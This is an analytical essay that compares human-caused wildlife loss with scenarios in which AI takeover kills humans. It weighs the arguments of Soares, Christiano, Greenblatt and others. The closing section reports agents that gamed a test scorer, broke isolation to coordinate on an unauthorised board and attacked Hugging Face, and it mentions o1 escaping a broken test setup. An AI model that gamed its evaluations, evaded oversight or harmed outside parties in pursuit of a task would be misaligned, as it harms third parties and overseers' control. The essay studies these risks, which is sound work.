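Whaling was the main cause of the marine loss. Blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales once made up 80 per cent of the weight of marine mammals, and industrial whalers hunted all four. Robert Rocha and two colleagues estimated that whalers killed 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. According to Scientific American, Rocha believes that no other hunt in history killed as great a weight of animals.

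A rough calculation suggests that whaling was big enough to explain the loss. A humpback weighs about 30 tonnes. If that was the average, the 2.9 million whales killed in the twentieth century weighed 87 million tonnes, close to the 90 million tonnes lost. The match is partly luck, because the whales were breeding throughout the century and whalers had killed many before 1900.

Ron Milo, who worked on the series, told Weizmann USA that most of the damage came in the mid-twentieth century and that the great whales have recovered only very partially since commercial hunting stopped about 40 years ago.

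### How much of the loss habitat loss could explain

Even if habitat loss had caused the whole decline on land since 1850, it would account for only a quarter of the total weight lost. Whaling, which is killing for use, caused most of the rest.

Hunting probably caused a good part of the loss on land too. The Weizmann Institute reports that African elephants alone weighed roughly 20 million tonnes in 1850, about as much as all wild land mammals do today. Savanna elephants now weigh about 1.3 million tonnes. Even allowing for the smaller forest elephants, the decline of African elephants must account for more than half of the 30 million tonnes lost on land. People have taken elephants' habitat as well as their ivory, and these figures don't show how much of the decline each caused, but farming was clearly not the only cause.

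Bar-On and colleagues estimate that human activity has also reduced the total mass of the world's fish by about 100 million tonnes of carbon, ten times as much as all living wild mammals contain. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the losses in the ocean since 1850 mainly to commercial fishing and whaling.

This is consistent with the evidence that habitat loss threatens more land species than hunting does. Large animals count for more in a total by weight. A savanna elephant weighs about three tonnes, as much as 150,000 mice of 20 grams each. Hunters prefer large animals, so hunting looks more important in measures of weight than in counts of species.

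### Species without records

The larger weakness is in the historical figures for land mammals. Pinnock reports that the researchers had historical population estimates for only 37 large species out of about 6,400. For the others, they "assume that their biomass remained constant since 1850", as quoted in Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

That assumption is surely wrong for many species, and it favours hunting over habitat loss as an explanation. If a farmer cleared a forest in 1900 and its monkeys and squirrels died, the series would show the loss only for species among the 37. Large species that hunters killed in great numbers are more likely to have historical records.

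Even if the unrecorded species made up all of the 20 million tonnes alive today and weighed twice as much in 1850, the sea would still account for most of the loss. The loss on land would rise from 30 to 50 million tonnes, and the sea's share of the total would fall from 75 to 64 per cent. Land and sea would have lost the same amount only if the unrecorded species had lost at least three-quarters of their weight. Some probably did, but others increased after people killed their predators or cleared land in ways that suited them. The sea therefore probably accounts for most of the loss since 1850, although the marine figures, which come from a model that combines population estimates with catch records, are also uncertain.

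### Losses before 1850

Starting the series in 1850 also leaves out earlier losses. Our World in Data uses an estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. If wild land mammals weighed 50 million tonnes by 1850, their total weight had already fallen by 70 million tonnes, more than twice as much as it has fallen since.

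Over that longer period, losses on land and at sea look roughly equal. About 40 million tonnes of the land loss came after people began farming, so much of the damage from habitat loss may have happened before anyone was counting wild animals. The earlier losses were of large mammals that disappeared as people spread across the world. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* inferred past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living large species. It found that human expansion explained their declines better than climate did, and estimated that the total weight of large animals had fallen by 92 to 95 per cent in 50,000 years. Like Andermann and colleagues' simulations, the study can't separate the effects of hunting from those of burning and land clearing.

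Estimates for periods so long ago are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in Barnosky's figure. Barnosky based it on the assumptions he considered most reasonable.

### Livestock did not replace wild animals one for one

The total weight of mammals roughly tripled in the series that starts in 1850, from about 380 to 1,160 million tonnes. Bar-On and colleagues found a fourfold rise since before the large mammals died out. Their estimate of the earlier total would have to be four times too low for there to have been no rise.

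Humans and domestic mammals have gained about 900 million tonnes since 1850, while wild mammals have lost 120 million. On land the gain is 30 times the loss, whereas the two would be about equal if livestock had only replaced wild animals. Farmers could raise so many more animals because they used fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops to grow more food than wild grazers ever had.

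Most of the fall in the wild share also comes from this growth. Wild mammals made up about 47 per cent of the total in 1850 and make up about 5 per cent now. If they had lost nothing at all, they would still have fallen to

180 / (180 + 1,100) ≈ 14%.

The weight of wild mammals has fallen by two-thirds, not the nine-tenths that a reader might infer from the drop in their share from a half to a twentieth. Farming may still be partly to blame for the loss, because raising livestock takes land and water that wild animals could have used. But the change in share doesn't show how much wildlife each extra cow displaced.

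### What weight leaves out

A species can die out without noticeably changing these totals. The entire population of the Malagasy giant rat, from Madagascar, weighed about 50 tonnes in the 2023 estimate. Red List experts have since revised its numbers, which cut the figure to about 5 tonnes but changed the total for wild land mammals, 20 million tonnes, by less than a thousandth of one per cent. White-tailed deer make up about 12 per cent of that total, so an increase in deer could hide the loss of hundreds of rare species. Total weight can also fall a long way with few extinctions. Marine mammals have lost about 70 per cent of their weight since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species. Population indices average the changes in many separate populations, so they measure neither total weight nor the number of extinctions.

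Biomass doesn't measure welfare either. A chicken in a crowded shed adds as much to the world's biomass as one of the same weight in a farmyard. The total weight of cattle is now about four times what it was in 1850, because people want their meat and milk. Brennan-Marquez might count this as mutualism, since the cattle get food and protection from predators, but their owners also decide how they live and when to kill them.

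## Population decline compared with extinction

A population can shrink a long way without the species dying out, so measures of population decline look far worse than the extinction record. The Red List records fewer than one in a hundred assessed species as having died out since 1500. Some headlines claiming that humans have wiped out 60 or 68 per cent of the world's wildlife since 1970 are based on a misreading of an index of population change, but even read correctly, the index looks far worse than the Red List figure.

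### What the Living Planet Index averages

The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) compiles the Living Planet Index from repeated counts of vertebrate populations. A population here is one species in one area, so elephants in Tanzania and elephants in South Africa count separately. The 2026 edition of ZSL's *Living Planet Index* covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. It reports that these populations declined by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, which works out at about 2.5 per cent a year. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) gives average declines of 85 per cent in fresh water, 69 per cent on land and 59 per cent at sea.

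This doesn't mean that 73 per cent of the animals have gone. The index averages proportional changes, whatever the size of each population, and it uses the geometric mean. For two populations, that means multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root. Suppose one population falls from 10 animals to 1 while another stays at 1,000. The ratios are 0.1 and 1, and

√(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.32,

so the index falls by 68 per cent. The number of animals falls from 1,010 to 1,001, or by 0.9 per cent. If instead the large population fell from 1,000 to 100 and the small one stayed at 10, the index would again fall by 68 per cent, but 89 per cent of the animals would be gone.

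Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) gives the example of black rhinos, which fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania and rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana between 1980 and 2017. The geometric mean of the two populations fell by 74 per cent, while their total fell by 95 per cent.

Averaging proportions is useful because a doubling in one place cancels a halving in another, and a rare frog counts for as much as an abundant fish. But the method can't represent extinction directly. A population that reaches zero has a ratio of zero, which would pull the whole average to zero regardless of the other populations. McRae, Marconi and colleagues explain in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* that the index team therefore adds a small amount to every count in any series that contains a zero.

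The Living Planet Index is poor evidence for the claim that a superintelligence would kill every human, because the index measures population decline and the claim is about extinction. Every population in the index could fall by 90 per cent without any species dying out. Declines are still relevant as a warning, since a species normally shrinks before it disappears. McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025) defend the index partly on this ground in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*. Declines are also better evidence than extinctions of how badly humans might fare if some survived.

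### How much a few populations matter

The geometric mean is sensitive to steep falls. If nine populations hold steady and a tenth loses 99 per cent of its animals, the index falls by 37 per cent. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested how much this mattered in an earlier dataset of 14,700 populations, which had declined by more than 50 per cent on average. When they removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines, or 2.4 per cent of the total, the average changed to slight growth. Removing the fastest-growing 2.4 per cent instead deepened the average decline to 71 per cent.

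They then used a statistical model to separate typical populations from extreme ones. About 1 per cent of populations were in clusters of extreme decline, which were more common among larger animals. The 98.6 per cent in the typical group had no overall trend, although land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals in the Indo-Pacific were clearly declining.

Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, objected that the method relies on year-to-year changes, which can hide a slow trend. When they applied it to global temperatures since 1880, it failed to detect global warming. North America lost 29 per cent of its birds in 48 years, but that is only about 0.7 per cent a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily mask. They also noted that the decline in the index returns if one removes the steepest rises along with the steepest falls.

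Loreau and colleagues are right about the removals, because dropping only the lowest values from a set of numbers raises its average. Our World in Data reports that in the 2026 edition, removing the most extreme tenth of populations in both directions reduced the decline only from 73 to 64 per cent. But Leung and colleagues were right that decline is far from universal. Our World in Data's *How the Living Planet project helps us understand changes* (2021) reports that about half the populations are stable or growing. The average falls so far because the declines tend to be larger than the increases.

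Short records make a bigger difference. Leaving out populations with less than ten years of data reduces the 2026 figure from 73 to 40 per cent. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, explain how sparse records could create a false decline. Suppose a population always has three animals, but surveyors miscount. In one pair of surveys they count three and then five, and in another they count three and then one. The errors are the same size, but

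√(5/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.75,

so the index falls by a quarter although the population hasn't changed. Toszogyova and colleagues also suspected that a few declining populations in the 1970s, when data were scarce, had pulled down the index for every later year.

McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who run the index, responded to the critics in a preprint. They recalculated the index with start dates of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time it fell by 2.5 to 2.8 per cent a year, so the 1970s data can't explain the decline. They also found that the critics' rules for excluding data would discard 79 per cent of the land populations in the American tropics, compared with 18 per cent in Europe and northern Asia. Wildlife is probably declining faster in the tropics, so leaving out sparse records could hide real losses.

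Both sides have a point, and McRae and colleagues concede that nobody has a benchmark for the true trend. The result also depends heavily on the index giving more weight to groups and regions with more species. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, calculated a decline of 58 per cent between 1970 and 2012 with this weighting and 20 per cent without it. Vertebrate populations have probably declined on average, but the 73 per cent figure is much less certain than the headlines suggest.

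### Recorded and unrecorded extinctions

Wiens and Saban counted 989 extinct species among the 163,022 assessed by June 2024, or 0.6 per cent. This is probably too low even for the assessed species. A reply to Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025) noted that the IUCN lists another 1,381 species as critically endangered but considers them probably extinct. Including them would raise the share to about 1.5 per cent.

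The IUCN has a good reason to wait before declaring a species extinct. If it does so too soon, people may stop protecting the habitat and looking for survivors, and the mistake can then cause the extinction. Conservationists call this the Romeo error, after Romeo, who killed himself because he wrongly believed that Juliet was dead.

The bigger gap is among species that nobody has assessed. Snails and their relatives account for 28 per cent of the recorded extinctions, although assessors have looked at only a tenth of mollusc genera. In 2015 Claire Régnier and colleagues estimated how many species in a random sample of land snails had probably died out. Extrapolating to all known species, they suggested that about 7 per cent might already be extinct. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine raised the estimate in 2022 to between 7.5 and 13 per cent since 1500, or 150,000 to 260,000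 species.

These estimates show how little we can learn about invertebrates from the official list, but estimates based on land snails may not hold for beetles or flies. Many snail species live on a single island, within reach of introduced predators like the rosy wolfsnail. A flying insect with a wide range on a continent is probably much safer.

Assessors have covered fewer than 3 per cent of insect genera. Wiens and Saban calculate that about 139 more insect genera would be extinct if the others had died out at the same rate as the assessed ones. They think this is probably too high because assessors seem to have sought out extinct insects. In 32 insect genera, assessors had covered only extinct species, although other species in the same genus were still alive. However, surveys of named species miss those that died out before scientists named them.

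### Do lost genera amount to a mass extinction?

A genus is a group of closely related species, so losing a genus usually removes more evolutionary history than losing one species from a large genus. Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, including 37 bird genera and 21 mammal genera. These losses represent 0.45 per cent of all genera with at least one assessed species, and 1.6 per cent each of bird and mammal genera. At least 79 of the 102 genera contained only one species.

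The concentration of genus extinctions in birds and mammals may come partly from how taxonomists group species. Bird and mammal genera average fewer than five species, compared with more than fourteen for amphibians, so fewer species have to die out before a whole genus is gone.

Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich are much more pessimistic. In 2023 they counted 73 extinct genera of land vertebrates and estimated that losing that many would have taken 18,000 years without people. They concluded that a mass extinction was under way and was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible", as Wiens and Saban quote them.

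Wiens and Saban reply that losing less than 2 per cent of bird and mammal genera falls far short of a mass extinction. Ceballos and Ehrlich had also plotted the running total of lost genera, which can only go up, instead of the number lost in each period. Comparing a rate over 500 years with one over a million years can also mislead, because extinctions often come in bursts. A short period inside a burst will look extreme beside a long average that includes quieter times.

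The disagreement is partly about what "mass extinction" should mean. Palaeontologists usually reserve the term for events that killed about three-quarters of all species, and losses so far are plainly well below that. But if assessed species kept dying out in the same numbers as over the past 500 years, three-quarters of them would be gone in about 60,000 years, which is very fast in geological terms. Ceballos and Ehrlich could therefore be right that the losses are heading towards a mass extinction, if they continue for that long. Their claim about human civilisation is weaker. Most of the lost genera lived only on islands, and Wiens and Saban found no evidence in the paper linking their loss to a collapse of the ecosystems people depend on.

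### Species that are alive but doomed or very rare

Extinction counts also leave out extinction debt, the species that past habitat loss has already doomed. When people clear most of a forest, some species disappear at once because they lived only in the cleared part. Others survive in the remaining patches, but in groups too small to last. A storm or a few bad breeding seasons kills off the group in one patch, and no neighbours are close enough to recolonise it. Eventually the last group dies out too.

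Ecologists often estimate the debt from the relation between area and number of species, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants. With a typical z of 0.25, a forest of 1,000 species that loses nine-tenths of its area should end up with

1,000 × 0.1^0.25 ≈ 560 species.

If surveyors still find 900, the debt is about 340 species.

This estimate may well be too high. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell pointed out in 2011 that removing every individual of a species takes more area than finding the first one. The formula describes how the number of species found rises with the area searched, so using it in reverse to predict extinctions from lost habitat tends to exaggerate the losses. People can also cancel part of a debt by letting the forest grow back before the species die out.

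The partial destruction that Levin considers unlikely is common among animals, since the Red List has about 50 threatened species for every extinct one. Extinction debt weakens this evidence against Levin, because some of the threatened species may be partway to extinction.

Other species may survive indefinitely but be too rare to fill their former role in an ecosystem, which ecologists call functional or ecological extinction. India's white-backed vultures fell to 0.1 per cent of their earlier numbers and could no longer clear the country's dead cattle. If humanity fell to 0.1 per cent of its present size, about eight million people would be left. This would count as survival, although most of what people value about civilisation might be gone.

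### The record as a base rate

People who forecast AI risk sometimes use species extinctions as a base rate. They treat advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable species, ask what share of other species humans have driven extinct, and adjust the answer for how AI might differ. Estimates from about half a per cent to 6 per cent have appeared in these discussions, but the possible range is much wider, depending on what is counted. The table's totals for mammal species combine Wiens and Saban's count of 6,234 species with the extinctions that Andermann and colleagues listed.

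| What is counted | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Assessed genera since 1500 | 0.45% |
| Assessed species since 1500 | 0.6% |
| Mammal species since 1500 | 1.3% |
| Assessed species since 1500, including those probably extinct | 1.5% |
| Mammal species in the last 126,000 years | 5% |
| All known species since 1500, extrapolated from land snails | 7.5–13% |
| Elephants and their relatives in the last 126,000 years | 88% |

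People did not cause every one of these losses, especially the earlier ones, so the figures are upper limits on the human share of the recorded extinctions.

The low figures at the top are somewhat reassuring. Most species have survived 500 years of growing human power, and Wiens and Saban found that 76 per cent of the extinct genera lived only on islands, which humans do not.

But many of the species counted in the overall extinction rate have had little to do with humans. A deep-sea fish counts as a survivor just as a deer does, even if no one has ever wanted the fish or used its habitat. Hawaii's land birds had much closer contact with people, and about 70 per cent of those species are extinct. If a superintelligence used most of the planet, Hawaii might be a better comparison than the overall rate.

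People had little power over most of the world's habitats for much of the 500 years in which the 0.6 per cent loss occurred. Averaged over the whole period, the loss is about 0.12 per cent a century, which would make human extinction this century seem very unlikely. But if the danger comes from meeting a much stronger party, and not from the passing of time, the relevant figure is the share of species that survive the whole encounter. For most living species that encounter isn't over, and extinction debt means that some of its effects have yet to appear.

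Other human species might be a closer match than birds or snails, because they competed with our ancestors for similar food and shelter. If one counts every known species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps 18, and blames our ancestors only for the loss of the Neanderthals, the extinction rate attributed to our ancestors is about 6 per cent. But many of the 18 died out before our species existed. Several others, including the Neanderthals, were alive when our ancestors began to spread, and none survives as a separate species. Researchers disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to their disappearance, and people today carry some Neanderthal DNA because the two groups interbred. With so few cases, a small change in what counts can move the rate from 6 per cent to nearly 100.

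A large number of species also makes the base rate look more precise than it is. All 163,022 assessed species faced the same powerful agent, humanity, so they are not independent tests of how powerful agents treat weaker ones. Humans need breathable air and fertile land, and some of them care about wildlife. If an AI had different needs and cared about different things, data on more species would add little evidence about how it would act.

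## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave humans alive?

Counting extinct species can't settle how an AI with different needs would treat people, so writers on AI risk also ask what a superintelligence would gain by using the things people live on and what it would give up by leaving those things alone.

The answer depends on whether the AI gives humans no weight or almost none. Indifference, as defined earlier, covers both, and the distinction made little difference in the animal cases. An AI that gave humanity almost no weight might spare it if the AI had to give up very little to do so, but one that gave it no weight would still have no reason to.

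### Soares's case and Christiano's reply

*But why would the AI kill us?* discusses what an AI would do if it didn't care about people at all. Soares argues that it could take Earth's energy as well as the sun's, as long as Earth's plants and animals hold more energy than it takes to collect them. He is answering the hopeful argument that the AI wouldn't bother with Earth because it holds so little energy compared with the rest of the universe. He recalls, though he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. Extra energy would let the AI expand sooner and reach some galaxies before they moved out of range.

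Soares doesn't expect trade to protect people either. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's materials into something more useful. An AI that could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do so.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the post that Soares should have asked how *much* an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano thinks an AI that spared people would mainly lose time. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Keeping Earth liveable might slow it down by something like a month. He guessed that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

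Fractions this small are plausible for an AI that plans over billions of years. Ten billion years is 120 billion months. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than that on goals such as protecting the environment. He concludes that even a tiny preference for people to live or die would outweigh the resources at stake and determine whether the AI spared or killed them.

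Soares answered that he had only been explaining what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he suspected it would build its own version of them and existing people would die anyway. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might end up remaking it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He did not claim to be confident that humanity would get nothing, and allowed that it might have a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

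Yudkowsky has also worked out a price. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines that an AI has enclosed the sun in solar collectors and could leave a gap for Earth. The gap would cost it the fraction of the sun's light that falls on Earth, which depends on Earth's radius and its distance from the sun in metres:

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

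The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he has no particular wish to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random $77 gifts, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

Yudkowsky is right that even if sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, the AI would still have to want to spare them. But he was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would keep Earth safe by itself, and Christiano doesn't think that. Christiano and Soares disagree about how easily an AI could come to care about humans, and neither has much evidence. Christiano thinks that minds acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it. Soares thinks that making an AI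 care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

Another difficulty with Christiano's argument is that a tiny share of an AI's resources could be a large amount. If an AI could reach several billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be several galaxies. It might mildly prefer that people stay alive but want the galaxies more. To save people, it would have to be willing to give up a small share of its resources, however much it could do with that share.

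### Greenblatt's 25 per cent

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on these possibilities in 2025. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt then puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

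0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive of any kind to keep people alive.

| Route to extinction | Chance | Kind of killing |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Mostly side effect, some for use or to remove |
| Winning or keeping power | 5% | To remove |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | Hostility in some cases |

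Habitat loss is an imperfect match for the cases Greenblatt describes. Industrial expansion could kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt also includes AIs that take the living world apart for its materials and AIs that kill people for being mildly in the way.

An AI might actively want to kill people without being hostile to them. Training might leave it with odd preferences about humans that lead it to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt counts this as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person without their consent. But this is closer to killing for use, because the AI would want something from its victims. An AI might also kill people to carry out a threat against someone else. The 4 per cent is therefore an upper limit on extinction through hostility, and it is only about a sixth of the total.

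Greenblatt reaches the 15 per cent in several steps. He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might have acquired it in training, or they might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans. A small motive might not be enough, and he puts the chance of that at 15 per cent, after allowing for the possibility that the motive is large. The chance that people are safe from industrial expansion is then

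0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

He lowers the remaining 28 per cent to about 25 because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He assigns 15 of those 25 points to outcomes where everyone dies, and the other 10 to outcomes where a large share of people die but some survive.

The result is very sensitive to the first number. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI caring even a little at 85 per cent, while one reader of the notes replied that he could not put it above 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has a good way of choosing between these starting points. If Greenblatt had started with 15 per cent, people would have been safe from industrial expansion only about 13 per cent of the time. If three-fifths of the other cases still ended in extinction, as he estimated, the chance of extinction by this route would have been about 52 per cent.

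A small motive to spare people would also do little to protect them from an AI that wanted to remove them. Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average, though he thinks the figure could be a majority or almost nobody. Levin, who argues that an AI would exterminate people because they resisted, would read that average as roughly a one-in-four chance that nearly everyone dies. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would kill more people, since it would be harder for them to be sure of winning without doing so. Christiano agrees, and thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that needed human allies for a while might even gain by killing fewer people.

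According to Redwood Research, an AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive could still destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. People who lived only in shelters maintained by an AI would fit the Red List's definition of Extinct in the Wild fairly well, as the Arabian oryx once did. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a more hopeful view of living standards, arguing that humanity will probably survive and may live well on modest resources, but with no power over its future.

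### Impatience, competition and neglect

Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI with a small motive to spare people might still let them die. It might be impatient, it might be racing against other AIs, or it might never get round to acting on such a minor goal.

A month's delay is cheap only for a patient AI. In Clark's harvesting model, an owner with a high enough discount rate kills the whole herd. An AI's discount rate, δ, would similarly affect the price of sparing people, because waiting a month reduces the present value of everything the AI gets afterwards by

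1 − (1 + δ)^(−1/12).

| Yearly discount rate | Value lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00008% |
| 2% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

At 10 per cent, the rate at which the owner in Clark's earlier example sold the herd, the loss from the delay is about 0.8 per cent of the total, or eight million times a billionth. Even at 2 per cent, the loss exceeds a thousandth of the total, which is Greenblatt's threshold for a large motive. He expects a large motive to outweigh these exceptions in most cases, but fairly ordinary impatience would outweigh some large motives too.

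His partial answer is that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power, because much of what it stood to gain would have lost its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to make a deal with people instead.

The harvesting model suggests that patience wouldn't be enough to save people, though. Clark's patient owner keeps a herd only for the income. If machines did all of people's work better, an AI would earn nothing from keeping people, and would have no more reason to keep them at a discount rate of zero than at 10 per cent. Only something like existence value would give it a reason, and a patient AI would give up little by acting on that reason.

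Even a patient AI can lose ground to a competitor by sparing people. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month. If only one waits a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If both wait, each keeps its half. Christiano thinks a conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

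The vaquita declined even though Mexico paid fishermen $74 million to stop using gillnets. Christiano's figure of $100 for a trillionth of humanity's yearly resources implies a total of about $100 trillion, so Mexico's payment was more than 700 billionths of the total. By this measure, people cared about the vaquita far more than Greenblatt's AI would need to care about humans. But each crew bore the cost of giving up its nets.

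Mexico's ban failed largely for lack of enforcement, so AIs might manage better than the crews if they could check on each other. If they had a reliable agreement to wait, they would all lose very little by waiting the month. Soares also doubts there would be a long race, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, this danger mostly disappears, and people's survival depends on that AI's goals.

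Neglect is harder to test. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work. An AI might have the same failing, although he thinks this is unlikely. Clark's model excludes it by assuming that the owner acts on every source of profit, however small.

The slow search for fishing gear that spares vaquitas is better evidence. Obstruction caused some of the delay, but much of it looks like ordinary neglect, because the search was nobody's main job. An AI building industry across a whole planet might be better at small tasks than a fisheries ministry, but it would have to attend to sparing humans early, before its factories had done the damage.

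### Solar panels on farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts AI disasters that kill all or almost all humans by intent, without estimating how likely they are. The first category covers unintended deaths. The other four cover deaths intended by states, institutions, individuals and the AI itself, in that order. An event that fits more than one category goes into the earliest.

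They illustrate each category with a story about a possible future that people can avoid. In the story for the unintentional category, language models take over business correspondence and humanoid robots become common. The robots win legal rights in many places, join the workforce and stand for office. By the early 2030s they do most of the world's producing and consuming, and people have little money or political power. In more and more regions, solar panels for machines become more profitable than crops. Food runs short, and some regions fill with pollution that harms people but not machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most other people starve within a few years.

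The people who starve die as a side effect, but the protesters are killed deliberately because they are a nuisance, as fruit bats have been in Mauritius to protect orchards.

Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless call the whole event unintentional and write that nobody involved has a goal of killing humans. This is hard to reconcile with the killing of the protesters. Under Critch and Tsimerman's own rule, an event counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. The protesters were trying to regain control of the political system, and if they had succeeded, people would presumably have kept the farms. Killing them removed what may have been the last chance to prevent the famine, which weakens the reply Critch and Tsimerman could make that the others would have starved anyway.

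The intentional category is also broad. In the story about an AI with its own intent to kill, the machines end up harvesting the biosphere, including people, for building materials and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman correctly class this as intentional, but killing people for resources requires no hostility, so their tree doesn't show whether an AI would hate people.

The solar-panel story challenges Levin's view that people would die passively only if an AI took away all their power almost at once. In the story, they lose it over several years through trade, law and elections, mostly because robots are better at the work. By the time people fight, they can no longer win. The story is weakest in assuming that governments and voters would let things go so far without seriously trying to stop it.

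Preventing the famine would also take few resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light it uses, but a machine economy of that size could still spare the farmland. But no single machine decides how much farmland to keep, and a company that left one field under wheat would earn less and feed hardly anyone. In this respect the story is much closer to the vaquita and the fishing crews than to Hawking's dam, where one engineer is in charge.

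### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about AI systems that do harm while pursuing a task. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what the agents did and why.

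noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the main figures. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and 700 of them took part in the attack. As far as the investigators could reconstruct the motive, the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the report, adds that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating.

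On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to help with their task, not out of hostility. Omohundro's chess robot would take other people's resources for a similar reason.

Yudkowsky had already used a milder case to argue that training on hard problems makes AI systems persistent. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise, and the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the target computer itself and made it output the answer. The 2026 incident is stronger evidence for his point because the agents kept going for days and harmed an outside company.

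In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". That is a fair judgment about how well AI companies control their agents, but the attack is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The agents were far less capable, and they were trying to do well on a test, which may be nothing like what a superintelligence would want. Even their motive is uncertain, because noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The 700 agents also came from one company and worked together in one test, so they aren't 700 independent examples.

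The agents also didn't have to choose between their task and anyone's life. They presumably expected the attack to help them a lot, so we can't infer from it what they would have done if leaving Hugging Face alone had meant giving up only a billionth of what they wanted. They would have attacked whether they gave the company no weight or very little.
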